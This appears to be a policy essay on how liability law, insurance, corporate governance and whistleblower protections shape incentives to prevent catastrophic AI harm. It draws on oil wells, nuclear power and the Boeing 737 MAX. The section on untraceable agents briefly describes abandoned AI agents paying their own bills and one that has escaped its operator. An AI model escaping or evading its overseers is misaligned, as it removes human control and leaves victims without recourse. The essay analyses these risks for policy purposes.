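When a company causes a death, the victim's relatives can usually sue, but human extinction would leave no relatives, no judges and no use for money. A company therefore expects to pay no damages for extinction, however rich it is and however strict the law. A disaster that destroyed the courts or the banks would have nearly the same effect, even if most people survived.

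The owners would still lose their company and their lives, which gives them a strong selfish reason to avoid extinction. But they may ignore everyone else's lives. Suppose 1,000 people own or run the company, they care only about surviving, and each values their own survival at $10 million. Together they have $10 billion at stake. On the curve in the running example, they spend $12.4 million and accept a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing everyone, or 1.6 million expected deaths.

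If all 8 billion people counted at the same rate, the best spending would be $44.2 million and the remaining chance of disaster would be one in 40 billion. Real precautions are unlikely to follow this curve that far, and most people care whether others survive. The calculation shows only how much of the loss self-interest leaves out. The rest of the incentive has to come from concern for other people, unless the law acts before the disaster, through regulation or extra damages for near misses.

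### Abandoned wells

Some dangerous systems have no owner, or none that anybody can find. Old oil and gas wells are a familiar example. In Marketplace's *Texas bill aims to prevent more orphan wells* (2025), an oil executive defines an orphan well as one without "a responsible and solvent operator". Thousands of wells in West Texas are no longer in use, and some leak salty water and methane.

The United States has an estimated 2.1 million unplugged abandoned wells, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Plugging one typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, so plugging them all would cost between $42 billion and $378 billion.

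A well has little value left to its owner by the time it needs plugging. If a well will earn another $20,000 and then cost $100,000 to plug, a rich company that has to plug it would be $80,000 better off without it. A company that expects to be bankrupt by then would gain $20,000 from owning it. Both companies therefore benefit if the rich one gives the well to the other, provided the duty to plug it is transferred too. The public then has to pay the $100,000 for plugging.

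Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue oil and gas wells change hands often and are especially likely to go to low-revenue firms. After a transfer, these wells produce about as much as comparable wells, but their owners are less likely to plug them. The study covers California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026). Small firms may also run old wells more cheaply, which would be a good reason to sell to them, but lower costs alone would not explain why they plug fewer wells.

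According to the energy-finance institute IEEFA, a failed company still has a duty to clean up under American bankruptcy law, and that duty has a high priority among its debts. But priority helps little if the company has nothing left, and a researcher interviewed in DeSmog's *With Bankruptcies Mounting, Faltering Oil and Gas Firms* described regulators as "first in line when there is nothing there".

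By this stage, the profit motive and the threat of a lawsuit are both gone. Money the state collected in advance may remain, but it is seldom enough. In 2015, more than a decade after the rule Boomhower studied, drillers' bonds covered only a sixth of Texas's clean-up costs (Pulitzer Center, 2021).

An AI company could face a similar choice after it withdraws a model that customers have installed on their own computers. The company earns nothing more from those copies but still has to pay people to watch for faults in them. Unlike the owner of a well, however, the company may still be selling newer models, and customers might punish it for neglecting the old one.

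### Released and stolen models

A trained AI model is largely a set of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. Some developers publish their weights. Users can then inspect the model and adapt it without asking permission, but they can also remove its safeguards. The developer cannot recall the copies or switch them off.

Each copy still has a user who gains from it and is responsible for what it does. But that user can replace a failed copy for free and may have very little money. The developer has more to lose, in reputation and in sales of related services, but it does not lose the model when somebody else's copy fails. It can also argue in court that a stranger altered the model and chose how to use it. The developer's incentive therefore has to work almost entirely before release, and it is weak if the developer expects victims to blame the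 user. The EU's exemption for non-commercial free software weakens it further.

Theft is different because a developer that has spent billions on a model has a large stake in keeping it from rivals. That stake includes the sales it would lose but not the harm a thief might do with the model, unless a court would hold the developer liable for the thief's crimes. Courts are generally reluctant to do that, though they may if the crime was foreseeable and the security was poor.

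The developer also has less to lose from a theft as the model ages. Once it has released a better model, a stolen copy of the old one takes fewer of its customers, but may be just as useful to a criminal. A company that used stolen weights openly would risk a lawsuit, but a foreign intelligence service or a criminal gang would have little to fear from one.

Meta lost control of the weights of its LLaMA model in early 2023. It gave them to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted them online. Meta could ask websites to remove the files, but it could not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

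### Agents that nobody can trace

Someone can rent a server under a false name, start an AI agent and abandon it. The agent may keep working as long as the bill is paid, and if it earns money it might pay the bill itself. Computer worms have posed a simpler version of this problem for decades, since a worm can keep spreading long after its author has lost interest.

Victims of an anonymous agent have trouble finding out whom to sue or avoid. If they have only a one-in-ten chance of tracing the operator, the operator expects to pay at most a tenth of the damages. In the running example, that would cut a rich owner's spending on precaution from $7.82 million to $4.50 million. Spending in that example begins only when an owner has $20 million to lose. The operator of an anonymous agent usually has far less to lose, so it would spend nothing.

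An operator who is still using the agent wants it to do its job and may correct mistakes that get in the way. This does not protect strangers whose losses do not affect the job, and the corrections would stop if the operator lost interest or the agent escaped.

Other companies can usually still cut the agent off, such as the one that rents out the server, the one that handles the payments and, if the agent uses a model over the internet, the model's developer. They have some reason to do so if they fear blame, but they would lose a customer who pays on time. An agent that runs on published weights doesn't need a developer's permission, so fewer companies can stop it.

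### State bodies

Unlike small drillers, governments can usually pay because they can tax and borrow, but victims often have no right to make them pay. In the United States, people can sue the federal government only where Congress has agreed to it. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows many claims for negligence by government employees, but not claims arising from decisions that involve policy judgment or from the armed forces' combat activities in wartime.

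The act does not allow strict liability either. In *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), people in North Carolina sued over damage they blamed on sonic booms from military aircraft. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the plaintiffs had not shown negligence. If a military AI agent damaged a civilian network even though its operators had been careful, the victims would probably lose for the same reason. Even when victims win, a central Treasury fund pays most judgments, so the agency responsible may not notice the cost.

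Foreign governments are even harder to sue. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a case against Ethiopia by a man in Maryland who said its agents had infected his computer with spyware. American law lets people sue foreign states over some injuries, but the court held that the entire wrongful act had to take place in the United States, and Ethiopia had planned the attack abroad. Someone harmed by an AI agent that a foreign government ran from its own territory would face the same obstacle.

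Private companies can share some of this protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court shielded military contractors from claims over a product's design if the government had approved the design in reasonable detail, the product matched it, and the contractor had warned of the dangers it knew about. A developer that built an AI system to the armed forces' specifications might use the same defence. Nationalisation, which Nolan lists among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus, would extend the government's own immunity to a frontier developer's work.

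A state body also has no shareholders to lose money and usually no customers who can leave. It still loses the use of a system that fails, and its officials may lose their jobs. Voters, legislators and inspectors can punish it if they find out about the harm, but finding out is harder when the program is secret. Other states can retaliate, and fear of this may be the strongest restraint on a government whose agents attack computers abroad.

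Immunity from lawsuits does not always make a public body careless. In the military hospitals that Frakes and Gruber studied, patients who could not sue did no worse than patients who could. Doctors there had professional standards to meet and could see what happened to their patients, whereas the operators of a secret AI program might never see the people it harmed.

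## Liability insurance as a source of supervision

A company that could never pay for a disaster has too little reason to prevent one. Liability insurance, which covers damages the policyholder owes to other people, gives the insurer a stronger reason to prevent it, as long as the insurer has enough money to pay. Before selling a policy, the insurer has to judge how likely a claim is, so it may inspect the company, charge more for greater danger, require precautions or refuse to sell. The insured company then pays every year for a loss that might be decades away, and it can lower its premiums by taking more care.

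Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the company gains less by preventing harm that somebody else will pay for. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers limit it by inspecting the company, making it pay the first part of each loss (the deductible), rejecting its claims if it broke the policy's terms, and tying its premium to its risk.

### What the premium has to reward

In the example of the AI company's risky release, a failure costs the company $100 million and outsiders $900 million. Without insurance, a company with $300 million in total spends $5.42 million on precaution. The table shows what it would do if the law made it buy cover for the outsiders' losses. The premium equals the insurer's average payout, with nothing added for expenses.

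| Arrangement | Spending on precaution | Chance of failure | Premium | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $5.42m | 0.67% | none | $7.42m |
| Flat premium | $3.22m | 2% | $18.00m | $23.22m |
| Flat premium, company pays the first $200m | $5.42m | 0.67% | $4.67m | $12.09m |
| Premium reflects half of each change in risk | $6.63m | 0.36% | $3.27m | $10.26m |
| Premium reflects the whole change in risk | $7.82m | 0.2% | $1.80m | $9.82m |

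With a flat premium, the company pays the same however careful it is, so it considers only the $100 million it stands to lose itself and takes fewer precautions. The insurer expects this and charges $18 million. Failure becomes three times as likely as it was without insurance. A $200 million deductible brings the risk back to its uninsured level but cannot lower it further, because the company has only $300 million to lose.

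When the premium fully reflects the company's risk, preventing a dollar of expected claims saves the company a dollar, so it spends the amount on prevention that is best for everyone. Real inspectors notice only some of what a company does, so real premiums reflect only part of each change in risk. In this example, the premium has to reflect more than 22 per cent of each change, or insurance makes the company more dangerous than it was without insurance.

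A company that could pay the full $1 billion would spend $7.82 million without any insurance. A perfectly priced policy would not change that amount, and an imperfectly priced one would reduce it. Insurance can therefore improve on liability only when something else has weakened the owner's incentive.

The company with $300 million would not buy the policy by choice. Even at the fairest price, it would be $2.40 million worse off, because it would be paying for harm that the victims would otherwise bear.

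Field evidence supports the distinction between flat and risk-based prices. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied leaks from underground fuel tanks after Michigan closed a state fund that had paid for clean-ups without charging riskier owners more. Owners had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for riskier tanks, and leaks fell by more than 20 per cent. In car insurance, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found strong evidence that American drivers take less care once they are insured. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them for a possible discount became 30 per cent safer.

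### When insurers reduce harm

Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) is the fullest attempt to explain this mixed record and apply the explanation to AI. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though other organisations funded the research. He asks how far companies' precautions fall short before they buy insurance, and whether insurers can correct the shortfall. He expects the largest gains from covering rare catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers, because customers already give companies some reason to prevent everyday product failures.

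Insurers do more to reduce risk when a few large policyholders carry most of it. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies above roughly $100 million. Specialised insurers do better than general ones, and mutuals, which belong to their policyholders, do better than insurers owned by investors. Competition can weaken these efforts, since an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a cheaper rival.

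An insurer can also save money by helping its customers win lawsuits instead of preventing accidents. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers hire lawyers who keep damaging findings about a breach hidden. Trout therefore favours strict liability, which leaves less to argue about in court. Under a negligence rule, a single insurer covering a whole industry might prefer to keep safety standards low, because courts tend to judge a company's care by what its competitors do.

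AI is hard to insure because insurers have few past losses to learn from. They usually enter a new market by selling small policies and waiting for claims, but that doesn't work for a catastrophe that may happen only once. Trout's comparison with other industries is moderately encouraging. In 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, American cyber insurers paid out only about 32 per cent of their premiums in claims. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped well with Covid-19, while business interruption insurers had not considered long lockdowns and lost heavily. Trout concludes that insurers price dangers fairly well once they have recognised them, but miss those nobody has identified. However, cyber policies exclude many of the worst events, so their profits are weak evidence of whether insurers could price a catastrophe.

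Many AI losses may also occur at the same time. If 1,000 businesses each have a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $1 million claim, their claims will average $10 million a year in total. If the accidents are independent, the total will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. If all the businesses use the same model and would all fail at once, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer faces a 1 per cent chance each year of a $1 billion bill. It must hold far more money in reserve and charge for doing so.

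Trout considers $20 billion the most that commercial insurers would cover for any company. He tested whether the largest developers could survive a liability of that size and thought that several start-ups would fail. Anthropic could now pay that much from its own funds, and a disaster large enough to bankrupt it would also be too large for private insurers. Trout already thought other problems mattered more, including overconfident founders and the industry's shared reputation. An insurer with its own money at risk might correct a founder's optimism, but only if it understood the technology well enough to disagree.

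### Nuclear power

In the 1950s American electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers were reluctant to cover a kind of accident that had never happened. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators of large reactors to carry as much private cover as they could buy, then $60 million. The government promised up to $500 million more, and the act capped total liability for an accident at the sum of the two. The same cover pays whether the operator or one of its suppliers was at fault, so victims do not have to work out whom to sue.

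Insurers shared the risk through pools, which now operate as American Nuclear Insurers (ANI). ANI employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on the findings. This is close to the risk-based premium in the table.

In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's money with the industry's. If an accident exhausts the damaged plant's own policy, now $500 million, the owners of all large US reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. With roughly 95 reactors, that adds about $15 billion. Liability stops there, and Congress has promised only to consider further help for victims. Clean-up and compensation after the 2011 Fukushima accident have cost Japan well over $100 billion, so the cap could leave most of a very large loss with the public. Below the cap, however, every owner has a financial stake in the safety of other owners' plants,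 since a company with four reactors could owe about $632 million for an accident at one of them.

In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a plant that ANI already insured. Nobody can say how many other accidents ANI's inspections had prevented. Little radiation escaped, and the insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Like Knight Capital, the plant's owner had a very large stake of its own in preventing a failure, and that was not enough to prevent one. The owner lost a nearly new reactor and faced a clean-up costing about $1 billion, with $300 million of property insurance.

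Reactor owners saw that one company's mistake could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. Within a year they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to inspect plants and grades each one. Some of the inspectors are engineers on loan from other operators. The owners also founded a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). Trout notes that a plant must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy and that INPO's findings influence the premium. NEIL mainly covers the owners' own losses, such as damage to the plant and the cost of buying electricity elsewhere. The best-known link between insurance and peer inspection in this industry therefore depends more on owners' interest in protecting themselves from loss than on their liability for harming others.

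American plants became much safer in the decades after the accident, but most of the improvement cannot be credited to insurers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, demanded better training, clearer control rooms and emergency plans. Its rules, INPO's inspections and NEIL's policies reached the whole industry within a few years, so there was no group of plants without them to use as a comparison. INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, and when that failed with one owner, it helped to force out the owner's two top executives by passing damaging information to the regulator. Insurance made reactors possible to finance, paid the victims of the one serious accident, and gave inspectors some influence over costs, but only the regulator could close a plant.

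AI developers, like reactor owners, are few and share a reputation. But most American electricity companies were local monopolies at the time, so they could tell each other what had gone wrong without losing customers. An AI developer that showed its test results to rivals might give away something valuable.

### Cover for AI in 2026

Businesses can claim for AI accidents under several ordinary policies. General liability insurance covers injury and property damage, and errors and omissions insurance covers faulty professional or technical work. Trout reports that in 2025 brokers expected such policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen so far, even though few of the policies mentioned AI. Courts tend to read unclear wording in the policyholder's favour, which gives insurers a reason to make it clearer.

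Many insurers have excluded AI from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, offered optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. Interest in exclusions was growing by July (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*), and by November they were spreading through both general liability and errors and omissions policies (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*). Most policyholders had not checked whether they were still covered. Other insurers have not changed their wording. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a market with no clear standard, where policies that do not mention AI could lead to disputed claims.

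Erin Kenneally says in Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026) that few companies have bought separate AI cover to fill the gap, though her company sells risk evidence to insurers. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes government measures to help a market for such cover develop.

The effect of an exclusion depends on whether the company can pay for the accidents it causes. A company that can pay must now cover the loss itself, which removes the moral hazard and gives it a good reason to take care. A company that can't pay has little reason to take care because it would not bear the full loss, and no insurer has a reason to inspect it.

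Start-ups such as Armilla and Testudo and established insurers such as Munich Re and Chubb sell specialist policies. In late 2025 these covered only small and medium accidents involving AI products. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might cover catastrophic risks up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of about 6 to 10 per cent of the maximum payout. He expects the market to fail for policies much above $500 million. Ordinary policies almost always exclude acts of war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which include some of the worst harms an AI system might cause.

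Frontier developers publish little about their own insurance. A job advert from Anthropic lists insurance for directors and officers, cyber incidents, technology errors and omissions, and property and casualty losses, but gives no coverage limits. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophe might be uninsurable, and the warning refers to insurers' expertise as well as their money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

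Sellers reports that Anthropic has also promised to cover some losses of other parties without limit. Such promises make a developer a kind of insurer for the people it does business with. They give it a greater stake in preventing the covered failures, but they do nothing for people it has no dealings with.

### Compulsory cover

Since the companies that most need supervision have the least reason to buy insurance, several writers want to make it compulsory, but the effect would depend on how the law was written. Trout expects little from a law that required many AI businesses to carry about $100 million of cover each for all sorts of harm, because insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could. The largest developers would also use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, so no outsider would examine them.

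He prefers requiring a handful of frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover against named catastrophes, from a financially strong insurer that is not a captive. Governments would encourage the developers to form a mutual like NEIL, and threaten to make insurers form a pool like ANI if the developers refused. At a premium of 10 per cent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. Anthropic could easily afford this, since *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its revenue at $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

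A $2 billion payout would hardly matter to Anthropic, because it is less than 1.5 per cent of the money the company had available at the end of September, so almost all the benefit of insurance would have to come from inspections and conditions. The insurer can enforce these only if it can refuse cover, which under a compulsory scheme would stop a developer's work. A mutual insurer run by a few rival developers might hesitate to refuse cover to a member but readily refuse it to a newcomer.

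Peter McCluskey, who writes about AI risk, has suggested a much larger requirement of $10 billion to $100 billion, building on Hanson's proposal of extra damages for near misses. He is less worried about developers who knowingly risk extinction than about overconfident ones who would still respond to the cost of a medium-sized accident. Even with an international agreement, he gives a 55 per cent chance that developers would find ways round the rule, because it is hard to define which research needs cover. He gives only a 10 per cent chance to the outcome he hopes for, in which development slows by a year or two and safety research increases, but he still considers the attempt worthwhile. The top of his range is five times the most cover that Trout thinks any company could buy, so developers or a government would have to fund the rest.

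Schwarcz and Wolff object that insurers will be unable to tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. Trout replies that insurers can demand specific precautions without pricing them exactly, as cyber insurers do when they require a second login step. Even a crude premium based on a company's size would discourage the company from releasing too much, though it would not reward better testing. He is more concerned that governments would rely on insurers and never build their own expertise. The nuclear record supports that concern, since INPO, the US nuclear industry's own safety body, needed a regulator's backing.

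### The state as insurer of last resort

Governments already act as unpaid insurers. After a large enough disaster, they would probably help the victims and might rescue the developer, and a developer that expects this has less reason to be careful. Trout suggests that the state should openly cover losses too large for private insurers and charge developers a premium that reflects the risk. The premium would work like a tax equal to the expected harm to outsiders. Because developers would pay it before any disaster, it could account even for the risk of extinction, after which no court could hold them liable. The government could spend the money on safety research.

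The state would have to set a price that reflects each developer's risk, which governments often do not try to do in public schemes. The American fund for oil spills is financed by a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one. Michigan's fund for leaking tanks had the same weakness. Developers would also lobby for a low price, and a cheap guarantee could be worse than none because it would encourage them to take risks at the public's expense.

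For the largest risks, the premium would depend mainly on the estimated probability of an accident. If each life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing 8 billion people would call for a premium of $80 billion a year, while a one-in-a-billion chance would call for $80 million. A government could not tell from past accidents which estimate was closer to the truth.

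## Managers and staff who do not bear the owner's loss

A company's owners bear the cost of damages, lost sales and insurance premiums. But managers and engineers decide how thoroughly to test a system and when to release it, and most of them own very little of the company. Michael Jensen and William Meckling set out the standard economic analysis of this agency problem in *Theory of the Firm* (1976).

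Jensen and Meckling begin with a manager who owns the whole firm and so pays for every dollar of waste or neglect. If the manager sells shares to outside investors and keeps only a fraction α, each wasted dollar costs the manager α dollars, so the manager wastes more. Investors can spend money on monitoring the manager, and the manager can spend money on winning their trust, for instance on an independent audit. Some loss remains because the manager still makes some decisions that the investors would not. Jensen and Meckling define the agency cost as the sum of the investors' spending, the manager's spending and the remaining loss.

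Investors who expect agency costs pay less for shares. A founder who sells shares therefore bears these costs in advance and has a reason to accept audits and other limits. This supports Hanson's view that owners usually find ways to keep their organisations under control. But investors reduce their offer only for losses they expect to bear themselves, so the share price does not reflect harm to outsiders.

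### An early release that pays the manager

Suppose a company could release an AI system three months early. Doing so would add $5 million to its profit but create a 1 per cent chance of a failure that would cost the company $1 billion. The expected loss from failure is $10 million, so an early release would leave the owner $5 million worse off on average, and the owner would rather wait.

The manager in charge receives 10 per cent of profit as a bonus, and the company pays it before anyone knows whether the system will fail. An early release therefore adds $0.5 million to the manager's bonus. If the system failed, the company would dismiss the manager, who would lose $3 million in future pay. A 1 per cent chance of losing $3 million is an expected loss of only $0.03 million, so the manager expects to gain $0.47 million and releases the system early.

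The company could hold back earlier bonuses and cancel them after a failure, but it would need to be holding $47 million to change this manager's mind, because a 1 per cent risk outweighs a $0.5 million bonus only if the manager stands to lose $50 million altogether. Shares could have the same effect, but the manager would need to own 9.4 per cent of the company. The board could also forbid the early release if it knew about the risk, but the manager probably knows most about it and has no financial reason to tell the board.

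Even a manager who shared the owner's interests perfectly would have no more reason than the owner to prevent harm to outsiders.

### Why bonuses can reduce testing

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied staff who have several tasks, some easier to measure than others. A software company can count the features an engineer finishes, but it can't easily count the accidents the engineer's testing prevented.

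Suppose an engineer on a flat salary spends 20 hours a week on new features and 20 on testing. The company then introduces a bonus for features. The engineer now spends 30 hours on features and, being more tired, only 15 on testing. Testing has fallen by half an hour for each extra hour spent on features.

Let B₁ be the value to the company of another hour on features, B₂ the value of another hour of testing, and s the hours of testing lost for each extra hour on features. If the company can measure feature work exactly, Holmström and Milgrom's formula sets the best bonus per hour at B₁ − sB₂. The bonus should be smaller if luck affects the measurement and the engineer dislikes risk. In this example s is one-half, so the company should pay no bonus if another hour of testing is worth at least twice as much as another hour on features.

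This result assumes that the engineer does some testing without extra pay, out of professional pride or interest in the work. Holmström and Milgrom use it to explain why many employers pay fixed salaries even when they could measure part of the work. They also suggest putting hard-to-measure tasks into separate jobs. An AI company could employ testers on fixed salaries who do not work on features, but the testers would also need authority to delay a release.

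### The Boeing 737 MAX

In early 2019 Boeing had orders for about 5,000 of its new 737 MAX jets, and the stock market valued the company at about $240 billion, so it had a great deal to lose if the aircraft was unsafe. The MAX's flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

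American regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing's market value fell by about $27 billion in the two trading days after the second crash, and its direct costs eventually exceeded $20 billion, including compensation to airlines. In 2021 it also agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal fraud charge, much of it to airlines.

*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), published by the Democratic majority on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the fullest account of the causes. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which airlines find expensive. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training, or $150 million on Southwest's first order of 150 aircraft. Boeing stood to lose $20 billion in such a disaster, so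 it would have gained by paying the $150 million if the training lowered the chance of one by more than 0.75 percentage points. The full cost of requiring training was higher, since other airlines might have bought fewer aircraft and Boeing was hurrying to match a new Airbus model.

Some people at Boeing had seen signs of danger. In 2012 a company test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. In 2017 the company learned that a light meant to warn pilots when the sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft, and it put off the repair until 2020. Boeing employed engineers to check designs on the regulator's behalf, and 39 per cent of those who replied to a 2016 survey reported possible undue pressure from the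 company. In the summer of 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, asked the head of the 737 programme to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Production continued. Investigators did not trace either crash to a mistake in the factory.

Many at Boeing seem to have believed that the aircraft was safe and that pilots would cope, and this record doesn't prove that any manager knowingly traded lives for a bonus. Ignorance is a weaker explanation for the months after the first crash, when the regulator estimated that the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. Boeing worked on new software while the aircraft kept flying.

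Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, lost his job in December 2019. He received no severance pay and gave up share awards worth about $15 million, but he left with shares and pension benefits worth about $62 million. Prosecutors charged one employee, a test pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

### The directors' duty to oversee

Shareholders rely on the board of directors to supervise managers. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have held since *In re Caremark* (1996) that directors must try to stay informed about serious risks. Shareholders who sue must show either that the directors made no real attempt to set up a system to report those risks, or that they set one up and then knowingly ignored its warnings. In both cases the directors must have acted in bad faith, so carelessness is not enough. The judge in *Caremark* called this "possibly the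 most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

For more than twenty years, Delaware judges threw out nearly all such suits at an early stage. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court let one continue. Three people had died after eating Blue Bell Creameries ice cream contaminated with the bacterium listeria. Blue Bell sold almost nothing but ice cream, yet its board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject. Inspectors had warned managers, but the warnings never reached the board. The court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor a risk so central to the business. The case settled for $60 million.

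Boeing's shareholders used the same argument. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed their claim against the directors to continue, because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss it. The directors' insurers, not the directors, paid the $237.5 million settlement. The money went to Boeing, because the directors owe their duty to the company, so the families of the dead had to bring their own claims.

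A suit against the directors of the software company SolarWinds shows how little a board may need to do to avoid liability. Hackers had hidden malicious code in an update that thousands of the company's customers installed in 2020. The board had given responsibility for computer security to a committee, which had not reported to the full board on it in more than two years. A judge dismissed the suit in 2022, partly because the board had such a committee and partly because the company had not broken any specific law on computer security.

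Loss of control is plausibly as central a risk for an AI company as listeria is for an ice cream maker. The duty gives the company's directors a good reason to set up a safety committee and read the reports, but much less reason to act on a vague warning, particularly if the dangerous activity is legal.

### Pay and control in AI companies

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares, which gives them some of the owner's stake, but the experience of banks suggests that owning shares does not guarantee caution. According to *The Wages of Failure* (2010), by Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann, the top five executives at Bear Stearns and the top five at Lehman Brothers together took out about $2.4 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, the year both firms collapsed. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), by Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz,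 found that banks whose chief executives had interests closer to those of shareholders did no better in the crisis, and perhaps did worse. Most of those chief executives had kept their shares and lost a great deal, so they had probably misjudged the risk.

Founders often hold much larger stakes than hired managers. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of Meta's shares but controls about 61 per cent of the votes. He would bear far more of a loss than a hired manager would, but the other shareholders cannot dismiss him. A founder may also care about being first or becoming famous, and one with a 13 per cent stake would enjoy all of that benefit while bearing 13 per cent of the shareholders' loss.

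Some companies have tried to give power to people who do not profit from the business. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not run the company without its staff. Altman returned within days, and three board members who focused on the safety of advanced AI lost their seats, according to Fortune (2024).

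Since OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, a non-profit foundation has appointed the directors of the business. An agreement with Delaware's attorney general requires those directors to put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' interests on questions of safety. Anthropic created a trust in 2023 whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose some of its directors. Neither arrangement has yet faced a public test like the one OpenAI's board faced in 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman.

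Holmström and Milgrom's advice about separate jobs also applies to how a developer organises its safety work. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had divided the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI told The Next Web that it had not disbanded the team, and that the research leaders involved all report to its head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The change may matter little if those leaders are judged mainly on safety, but testing is likely to suffer if they also have to meet release dates.

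### Staff who raise concerns

Employees often learn about a danger before the board does, but they may gain very little by reporting it. Suppose an engineer holds $2 million of shares in a company worth $100 billion, and a warning would reduce the chance of a $1 billion failure by one percentage point. The warning would be worth $10 million to all shareholders combined, but only $200 to the engineer. Even a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing the shares by speaking up would cancel that gain.

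Daniel Kokotajlo risked much more when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose nearly $2 million in shares as a result (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then complained publicly that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns.

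American whistleblower laws mostly protect private employees who report illegal acts, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, goes further, but according to Sayidali and colleagues it protects safety warnings only if the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion of damage. Late amendments also narrowed which employees it covers, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect AI staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger, even if no one has broken the law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed adding almost the same text to the annual defence bill.

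Staff can be more cautious than owners, since they share the physical danger and many chose the work because they worry about that danger. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). But managers can overrule them. Before that summer's breach of Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, and executives replied that tests had to move fast, according to a congressional letter described in Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026).

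### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a research organisation that OpenAI had asked to examine the breach independently.

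OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). It told NPR that each had done so more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also said in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

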